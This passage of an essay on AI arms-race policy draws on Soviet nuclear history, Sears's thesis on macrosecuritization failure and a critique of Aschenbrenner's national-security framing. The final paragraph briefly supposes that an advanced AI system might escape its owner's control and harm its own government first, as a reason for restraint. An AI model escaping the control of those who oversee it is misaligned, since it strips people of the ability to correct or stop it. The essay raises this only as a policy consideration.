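Soviet leaders knew early on that nuclear war threatened everyone. In March 1954 Kurchatov and other scientists warned them that as few as 50 to 100 thermonuclear weapons could end all life on earth. Nikita Khrushchev, who became party leader in 1953, said he could not sleep after his first briefing on nuclear weapons. Yet by the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons.

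Nathan Sears, a political scientist, tried to explain such outcomes in his 2023 University of Toronto doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*. He drew on securitisation theory, which holds that an issue becomes a matter of security when somebody with authority calls it a threat to survival and the audience agrees. Governments can then justify extreme measures. When the nation's survival is at stake, they arm and keep secrets, but when humanity's survival is at stake, they can justify restraint and limits on their own sovereignty.

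Sears studied ten cases of how great powers responded to dangers to all of humanity, including climate change and AI. He found that where they failed, each power had come to see the danger mainly as a matter of national survival. His clearest example is the failure to bring atomic energy under international control. The powers at least partly succeeded with the ozone hole, biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons, where they saw the danger as shared.

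One critic has applied this to Aschenbrenner, whose *Situational Awareness* mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Three of its seven uses of "existential" refer to the race with China, and only one clearly refers to AI as a danger to humanity. The critic argues that Aschenbrenner is helping to create the contest he claims to describe. The critic also doubts his plan to spend part of an American lead on safety, because a government that has defined AI as a matter of national survival will find it hard to slow down. The Manhattan Project offers some support for this doubt. The United States began it out of fear of a German bomb, but continued it after American investigators found, by the end of 1944, that Germany was nowhere near having one.

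Governments that already distrust one another are more likely to describe a danger in national terms and less likely to cooperate, so the framing in Sears's evidence may be a symptom of the rivalry. The dates in China's record have the same weakness. Sears's cases also differ in what a country could gain by cheating. A country that secretly kept making ozone-destroying chemicals would have saved some money, while one that secretly kept its atomic bombs could have threatened every other country. Still, describing a danger as shared has little downside, and it gives officials who favour restraint an argument they can use at home.

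Early nuclear history also fits the simpler view of Rendall and colleagues that leaders must experience such a danger before they take it seriously. Stalin's government ignored a sound technical report in 1941 but mobilised a ruined country after Hiroshima. With AI, the first convincing experience may be a disaster or a weapon in a rival's hands, and leaders would then probably think of their own country first.

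### How far the precedents apply to AI

Governments built nuclear weapons, whereas companies build AI. Truman could order a hydrogen bomb, so Beria had good reason to take his statement as a plan. Amodei can direct only Anthropic, and the congressional commission that called for a Manhattan-style AGI programme in 2024 had no power to order one. Chinese officials should therefore discount American statements about AI more than Beria discounted Truman's. But companies in both countries, like the Soviet weapons designers, can use a rival's boasts to win money and protection for projects they already wanted.

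AI is also harder to count than missiles. Inspectors could watch soldiers destroy the missiles covered by the 1987 treaty. Soviet engineers also understood the physics of lasers well enough to work out how to defeat them, and that confidence allowed Gorbachev to stop worrying about SDI. Chinese experts may likewise decide that superintelligence is far off or that sabotage could stop it. If they cannot reach either conclusion, American claims about a decisive lead will be harder to dismiss than Reagan's were. But imitation could end a lead in AI sooner than the four years that the atomic monopoly lasted, which gives Beijing less reason to panic.

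Unlike an atomic bomb, an advanced AI system might escape its owner's control, which gives a government a selfish reason for caution that Stalin never had. A Soviet bomb mainly endangered other countries unless they retaliated, but an AI that China lost control of could harm China first. As Tegmark argues, a government with that fear can hold back without trusting its rival, so a warning about loss of control might succeed where Bohr's appeal probably would not have. Leaders would have to believe the warning, though, and the scientists who warned the Soviet leadership in March 1954 had a better bomb ready by November 1955.
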